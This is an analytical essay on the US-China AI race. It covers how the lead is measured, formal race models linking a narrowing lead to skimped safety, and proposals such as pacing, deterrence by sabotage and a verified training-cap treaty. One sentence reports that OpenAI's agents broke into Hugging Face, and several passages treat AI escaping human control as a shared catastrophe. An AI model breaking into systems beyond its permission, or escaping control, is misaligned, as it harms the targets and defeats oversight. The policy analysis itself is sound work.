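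The disagreement is partly about what to count. Anthropic measured who led the work, using ratings by its own models, while Google DeepMind's October finding was about how fast its models were improving. An AI could take on a quarter of the work without making the whole process much faster if researchers still had to wait for computing power or human decisions.

If research accelerates, measuring the lead in months becomes misleading. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and starts to progress 25% faster than its rival. A year later, the rival will have reached a level that the leader passed about seven months earlier, so the lead will appear to have grown by only a month. But at its own pace, the rival will need nine months to reach the level the leader has attained by then.

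### What could reverse it

China has not taken the overall lead on Epoch AI's index since 2023, but Chinese models have led on narrower measures. K3 led in front-end coding in July, and The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 had topped a ranking of agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. China might therefore take the lead one measure at a time, with no moment when both governments agree that it has done so.

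Energy is China's most obvious long-term advantage. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres use a lot of it. For now, chips limit Chinese developers more than electricity does, so spare electricity mainly helps them run larger numbers of less efficient chips. It would help much more if Chinese factories learned to make good chips in large numbers. China's strength in manufacturing might also give it a lead in robots and other physical uses of AI while the best language models are still American.

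Adoption could matter as much as the quality of the best model. Companies and governments can run open-weight models on their own computers, which makes Chinese open-weight models attractive to countries that do not want to depend on an American supplier. Widespread use brings the supplier revenue and practical experience, and lets it influence technical standards. The United States could then have the most capable model while much of the world builds its systems on Chinese ones.

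A new method could reverse the American lead fastest. If progress came to depend more on such a method than on computing power, China could move ahead despite having fewer chips. To stay ahead, it would have to keep the method secret or improve on it quickly, because an American company that learned of it could apply it with far more chips. Secrecy is harder because Chinese companies often publish their models.

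### Racing to the precipice

Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how a change in the lead affects the risks that competitors take. In the best-known one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

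A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so it could expect at most that much. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

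s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e or full safety if the lead is larger than e. With e at 0.5, the results are:

| Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower then expects 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, from letting the leader win, and could get no more by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3. A narrower lead makes the race more dangerous because the leader can take fewer precautions before its rival would gain by undercutting it. Lower enmity also makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.1, halving e to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

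The model predicts certain disaster at parity because the slightest cut in safety wins the race when the teams are exactly level. Luck would partly decide a real race, so the model overstates the risk at parity, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities, including their own. In an example with two teams, e is 1 and each team is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, each expects to win half the time. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount. The gain from the cut equals the loss when the safety level is 0.5, so both teams choose that level and the chance of disaster is 50%.

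If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. This information makes the race safer when it reveals a lead of more than 0.5, which happens only a quarter of the time. More often, the teams learn that they are close and take fewer safety precautions.

This result counts against the view that rivals should always tell each other more. Better information can prevent the kind of miscalculation that, in Fearon's account, preceded the war of 1904, but a government can also learn from it that rushing a little more would put it ahead.

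### Models in which rivals can wait and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and cannot observe its rival and react. Later models relax this and other assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's "Safety Not Guaranteed" (2022) describes a race over time to deploy a risky technology, in which waiting allows further learning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects how much rivals invest in safety.

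The value of waiting gives a leader a difficult choice, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a system is 70% likely to be safe if the leader uses it now and 90% likely if it waits a year. The leader values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Using the system now is worth 0.7. If there is a chance q that the rival catches up within the year and immediately uses a system that is 70% safe, waiting is worth

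0.9(1 − q) + 0.35q.

Waiting is better only if q is below about 36%. A secure leader can wait, but one that expects its rival to catch up soon may hurry, even though both would be safer if it waited.

A model from September 2026 gives more reason for hope about close races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms sometimes slow down even though no contract or government forces them to.

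The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from moving faster. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of maximum development speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
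| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms level with safety research will not keep pace with it for ever |
| Between that value and (1 − g)α | Racing and slowing down can both be stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Racing at all times is no longer stable, but slowing down is |

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. The leader does best to slow down if it expects its rival to catch up and then slow down too. If it expects the rival to go on racing, racing is worth slightly more to it (0.3448) than slowing down (0.3396). Only the leader's expectation differs between the two cases, so a believable agreement could move the firms from racing to slowing down.

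In this arrangement, the leader slows or pauses while the follower develops at full speed, and they restrain themselves together once they are level. This avoids the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, which required the follower to stop first. However, the leader must voluntarily give up its advantage. It will do so only if safety research is not too far behind, since otherwise it would lose too much growth and face too much danger while it waited.

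Restraint is harder when firms can hide new models, because a firm that develops a system in secret for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if rivals discover new systems soon enough. When the danger is very high, restraint can last however long discovery takes. When it is low, restraint fails even if rivals see new systems immediately.

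This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which information is harmful. The results differ because teams in that model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just makes them hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, each team can threaten to speed up if it sees the other do so, which discourages both from speeding up. The United States and China can watch and respond to each other for years, so the later model is probably closer to their situation. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, although they built the model for firms that care only about profit.

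*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers whether two countries would observe a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. If both pause, the country in front still has the better chance of eventually winning, given by

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead, σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing reduces the chance of a safe outcome to 85%. A safe winner gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning.

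In this model, a wide lead makes the leader content with a joint pause but makes the follower harder to satisfy. Suppose a disaster is worth nothing and the lead is twice σ, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning. A pause is then worth at least 0.88 to the leader, more than the 0.85 it would get from racing even if it were certain to win. The follower has a 12% chance, so if the winner takes everything, a pause is worth only 0.12 to it and it may well prefer to race. It is sure to prefer the pause only if W is no more than about 0.17. If the two countries are level, that limit rises to 0.3 for both.

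### What the models imply for a changing lead

These models mostly assume that a disaster harms everyone. That is reasonable for an AI that escapes human control, but less so for an accident that disables one country's banks. A government that expected its rival to suffer most of the damage would take more risks than the models predict. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore harm to the public, and a government that took that harm seriously would be more willing to slow down than those firms are.

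Competition is only one reason to develop AI quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates competition between rivals from impatience for the benefits of AI and from each developer's neglect of the risk it imposes on others. The size of the lead mainly affects competition, so an American government far ahead of China might still move fast because it wanted cures and economic growth soon.

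If the lead narrows and the two countries have no agreement, the work of Armstrong and colleagues implies more danger, because the leader can no longer take as many precautions without risking its lead. An agreement therefore becomes more valuable, and perhaps also more acceptable. The trailing country has less to lose from a moratorium, and the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has to give up less of its lead before both can slow down together. This fits the Soviet Union's willingness to negotiate once it approached parity.

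In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider lead makes the leader safer, but only because teams can use a lead for nothing except precautions. Real governments can also use a lead to gain more ground or to avoid new rules, as Trump proposed in September 2026. A wide American lead can also leave China with little reason to accept a freeze.

In most of these models, China taking the lead would only swap the names of the two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes identical players, so it doesn't address which of them should lead. But a gradual change of leader has to pass through parity, where Armstrong and colleagues expect the greatest risk, and a sudden breakthrough would shorten that period. The models also leave out the commitment problem and what a declining leader might do to prevent the change, such as attacking its rival's data centres or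 cutting off its chips. They may therefore understate the danger of a change of leader that both governments can foresee.

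## Proposals for AI agreements and how each would fare if the lead changed

Five proposals for managing AI competition between the United States and China differ widely on what the United States should do with its lead. One would use it to improve safety, while another would give it up in exchange for a worldwide halt. All five were written when the United States was ahead, and some would make much less sense if the lead shrank, grew or passed to China.

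### Bargaining from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for bargaining from strength in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to build a lead of a year or two, which would leave time to make superintelligence safe. The United States would offer China a deal once Beijing could see it was going to lose. Under the deal, China would share in the technology's peaceful benefits and accept rules against its spread.

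The Baruch Plan failed partly because Stalin expected to have his own bomb within a few years. Aschenbrenner's version avoids this problem by waiting until China has no prospect of catching up. But by then nothing would oblige the United States to keep its promises, and Chinese leaders could foresee that.

The plan proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would start to reduce the lead before there is any deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as the two sides can verify compliance.

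According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply that quotes Amodei's passage on China, Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. He fears that if they slowed down more, China would pull ahead and be able to dominate them militarily.

Under this rule, the leader can delay its development by no more than the length of its lead, however gradually it slows, unless its rival slows down too. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and slow to three-quarters of their former speed, while Chinese companies continue at the same pace. China catches up after 32 months, by which time American development is eight months behind where it would have been. If the Americans halve their speed instead, China catches up after 16 months, and the total delay is again eight months.

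Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The largest recent estimate of the average American lead is shorter than that, at about eight months. Slowing American development might also slow Chinese companies a little, since they learn from American models, but most of the remaining time would have to come from slowing China by agreement or by restricting its chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", but he rejects a general pause.

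Anthropic has so far given up only a little of the American lead over China. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If each new generation set American companies back the full 90 days and China did not slow down, an eight-month lead would be gone within three generations.

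Critics disagree about how much the lead is worth. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, says that people who fear China will win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. If so, the United States can safely delay longer than Amodei's rule suggests. An essay in Lawfare argues that military technology spreads so quickly that a temporary lead brings little reward. Bauschard asks what the lead is in, since one country could have the better models and the other more factories and robots. Computing power is part of the answer, though it is not enough on its own to build drones. Anthropic's essay on two scenarios for 2028 calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies are well ahead in it.

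If the lead narrowed, Amodei's rule would permit less caution just as the race became more dangerous. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response to a narrowing lead was to collaborate with China. They were writing after a Chinese model had matched recent American ones.

A wider lead would give Washington more to offer and more time, but it might make China harder to satisfy. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect Beijing to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington can get a mutual deal only if it is prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders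 might then move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort.

If China took the lead, the rule would not let American companies slow down at all. If China followed the same rule, only the leading country could slow down, and at parity neither could. That is when they would need an agreement, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that one is possible.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

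Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a system that relies on threats instead of promises. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

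Keeping such a standoff stable would take some cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

One advantage of deterrence over a treaty is that nobody has to trust a rising power to keep its word later. But when no bargain is possible, Fearon's model predicts that a declining state will launch the kind of attack being threatened. The proposal is meant to make the threat so credible that nobody has to carry it out.

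*Superintelligence Strategy* points out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The precedent also shows the weakness of relying on such attacks, because the United States did not carry one out even though it was far stronger than China and had years of warning.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, especially if an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close, but identifies three problems. The threats could lead to military escalation. They would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently. And if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose partly address the first problem, since clear warnings make misjudgment less likely,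 but do little about the third.

The arrangement would probably be most stable with a narrow lead, because neither side would seem about to achieve dominance and each could damage the other. As the gap widened, the trailing country would have more reason to attack but perhaps less ability, since the leader could use its better AI to defend its networks. The same would be true if China led, and Washington would then have to decide whether to attack Chinese data centres or accept the result. If the lead changed gradually, first one side and then the other could have a reason to act quickly.

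### A verified limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to stop the race before anyone builds superintelligence. Its researchers wrote a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base the limits on the number of operations used to train a model:

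| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 15 times.

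To enforce the limit, the parties would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move any large group of them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep a group of chips outside those buildings more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking. The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect, and would support the ban with interviews and whistleblower protection.

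Scher and colleagues think the whole world has to take part. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, they expect another developer to reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The parties could change the thresholds while the agreement was in force, and a small council is meant to make such changes quick.

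The proposal openly gives up the American technological lead. However, countries could keep using AI already considered safe, so the United States would start with better models and mainly lose the means of staying ahead. China might object to starting behind, as it objects to a freeze on warheads. Martin and Kelly (2026) nevertheless conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their conclusion is easier to accept if both governments think superintelligence would endanger them whoever built it. Scher and colleagues believe it would, but admit the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

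Washington would find the treaty easier to accept if the US lead narrowed, because it would be giving up less, and harder if the lead widened. If China moved ahead, the United States would have more reason to want a halt and China would have less, unless China's fear of losing control of AI outweighed the prospect of winning.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Almost every technology that armies use also has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of them. To explain why, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and found that two features matter. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, a state can disguise cheating as civilian use, so its rivals need closer inspections. The second is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, because inspecting a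 widely used technology reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Limited to a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles | Close inspection reveals too much, but states need less of it, as with warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Close inspection needed, and states can often accept it, as with nuclear technology | Both problems at once, as with drones and cyber weapons |

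Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in it. This finding helps explain failures that Coe and Vaynman's broader trade-off between transparency and security would also predict. Technology is only one influence on whether rivals agree, however.

A general-purpose AI model seems to belong in the dead zone. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, without any change that an inspector could see.

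The draft treaty avoids part of this difficulty by banning large training runs for any purpose, so inspectors would not need to judge whether a run was military or civilian, as in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They would only have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. But the disclosure problem would remain, because anyone with continuous access to a country's largest data centres could learn a great deal about its companies and perhaps its armed forces.

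Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also object, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, that no measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 that looked the same from outside. The lack of such a test is a serious problem for limits on what models may do, but less so for limits on training, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity. For now, Fujimoto and Benz consider information exchange and other confidence-building measures more practical than caps.

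### Sharing safety research

Rivals could also cooperate on technical AI safety without limiting AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and co-authors asked which kinds of research that rivals could share would not be too dangerous, since joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols were among the more suitable subjects.

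A method for proving that a data centre is not training a large model gives neither side a better model, and both need to understand it to trust the results. A protocol might set out which tests a company should run before releasing a model, without revealing how the model works. By contrast, a technique that makes a model follow complex instructions more reliably would improve safety but also make the model more useful to an army.

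IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify a future agreement. National AI institutes would work on the same problems.

Verification research may help a cheat avoid detection, and meetings between experts may give spies an opening. Accusations of spying helped end cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s. These risks are smaller if the two sides work on equipment built for the purpose, away from their real data centres, and if the verification method still works when its design is public. Modern encryption meets that last condition, but few methods for checking AI chips do yet.

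Of the five proposals, developing better inspections depends least on the size of the lead. The leader has little to lose by it, and a country that expects to fall behind would want to be able to check its rival later. A narrow lead would make both sides more careful about leaks, since a small technical gain might change which country is ahead. If China took the lead, the United States would benefit from already having the tools. However, the proposal would not slow AI development, and both governments could spend years improving inspections without intending to sign a treaty that uses them.

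### Refusing any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They write for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington research institute that has long criticized nuclear arms control. They think China wants international limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and so gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up, and because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it.

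Dodge and Hochberg draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail. In Gray's view, states compete in weapons because their political aims conflict, and the hostility that makes limits desirable also prevents them from agreeing on any that matter. States on good terms can easily agree on limits but have little need for them. Dodge and Hochberg see the rivalry over AI as a dispute about who will shape the world order, which they believe no treaty on AI can settle.

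The naval treaties and the ABM Treaty are good evidence against Gray's theory, because both put real limits on likely enemies for more than a decade. A defender of Gray could answer that such limits last only until one side badly wants to exceed them, as Japan did. That is partly true, but this defense makes the theory hard to test, because any agreement that works can be dismissed as one that did not matter. Even a temporary limit would be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

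The charge of cheating has more support. Germany violated the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty, and the United States and its allies found that Russia had broken the INF Treaty. But other countries knew about these violations, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the victors lacked the will to act against Germany. Moscow also largely kept to the limits of START I and New START. This record is a reason to insist on inspections and plan a response to violations, but it doesn't prove that no treaty can work. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that inspections of AI cannot work, so the best evidence for their case is Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

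Dodge and Hochberg make a weaker case that China wants to slow AI down because it is behind. China is also far behind in nuclear warheads, but that has not made it want limits on them. If being behind made it want to slow AI down, it should also have welcomed the slowdown that American companies proposed in September 2026, but its foreign ministry rejected the proposal. Beijing may want access to technology more than limits, though that would support another part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument, that China uses talk of cooperation to catch up.

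Instead of agreements, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, the equipment to make them, cloud computing, software and skilled people, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. If that means American leverage halves in that time, a quarter to a half of it would remain after a decade. Schiffer (2026) is more pessimistic, and says in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads. The reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that the controls can still affect how far behind China is.

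If the lead narrowed, Washington should, by Dodge and Hochberg's reasoning, tighten controls and move faster, which would increase the danger of accidents. A wider lead would count as success, but Beijing might feel that it was running out of time to act. The policy would be worst prepared for a Chinese lead, because Washington would then want the restraints it had refused to discuss, and by the same reasoning Beijing should refuse them.

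### Chinese views of the leader's terms

Chinese officials object more to rules that preserve another country's advantage than to safety rules as such. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation and an action plan for cooperation on development and regulation. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules. They are probably right, but Bessent's wish to spread American practices and values could be described the same way.

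A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together came with strict limitations. In later essays, Amodei says he would keep the chip controls during any coordination, a condition that matters more to China.

China might accept less in private than it demands in public, as Japan did in 1921. Its position could also change with its relative capability, as its view of nuclear treaties changed after it acquired nuclear weapons. If China led in AI, it might be much less troubled by exclusive groups.

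### Designing for a lead that moves

An agreement can set the same cap for both sides or fix a ratio between their computing power. The invented figures below show how much each country would give up if both were limited to 10 units, or if the United States were limited to 30 and China to 10.

| Situation | What each could build (US, China) | Given up under an equal cap (US, China) | Given up under a 3:1 ratio (US, China) |
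|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 30, 10 | 20, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Narrower lead | 30, 20 | 20, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Wider lead | 60, 10 | 50, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Inverted lead | 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 0, 30 |

The ratio requires neither country to give anything up at signing, so it is easier to agree on. But if China catches up, the burden falls on China alone, which would give its leaders a grievance like Japan's in 1934. The equal cap is hard on the United States at first, but the burden evens out as the lead narrows, and both countries are still giving something up after the lead changes hands. An equal cap therefore suits a shrinking lead better, if the United States is willing to sign. It suits a growing American lead poorly, because the United States then gives up more each year and gets no more in return.

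A cap on training compute would also weaken over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil whose members would meet at least once a year to review the cap.

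A review may fail if both sides must agree to every change, because the country with better researchers gains from keeping the limit unchanged. The naval powers had this problem at their review conferences. The agreement could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless both parties agree to keep it. Another clause could deal with outsiders, as the naval escalator clauses did, by letting the parties respond together if a third country began a banned training run.

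The lead would be a poor trigger for an agreement's provisions, because estimates of the lead in 2026 differed by several months and each government would choose the measure that suited its own interests.

Fixed terms also allow flexibility, because the parties can renegotiate when each term ends. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum post about how officials might prepare for a slowdown, describes an interim deal followed by a durable one. Its questions include what would happen if a Chinese company made a breakthrough or hid a large data centre. A short first term limits the damage from such surprises and lets the two sides adjust to a power shift in small steps, which Powell's theory favours. But each renewal also gives a rising power a chance to hold out for more. The parties could reduce that temptation by keeping the old limits in force for a set period while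 they negotiate new ones.

Exit notice gives the other side time to respond. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years, but AI models take less time to build than battleships, which took years. A training cap would leave each country's chips in place. If the United States had ten times as many chips as China, a banned training run that took the United States one month would take China ten. Even with six months' notice of an American withdrawal, China would finish nine months later if both countries started training when the limits ended.

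The side with more chips would therefore lose less by leaving the agreement, and its rival knows this throughout the negotiations. A longer notice period would not remove this advantage. The parties could reduce it by limiting their stocks of chips as well as their training runs, or by spreading the chips among sites too small for a large run. If they did not want to limit stocks, they could agree to renegotiate when the balance of chips changed by a set amount. Inspectors could count chips more reliably than they could measure a lead in months.
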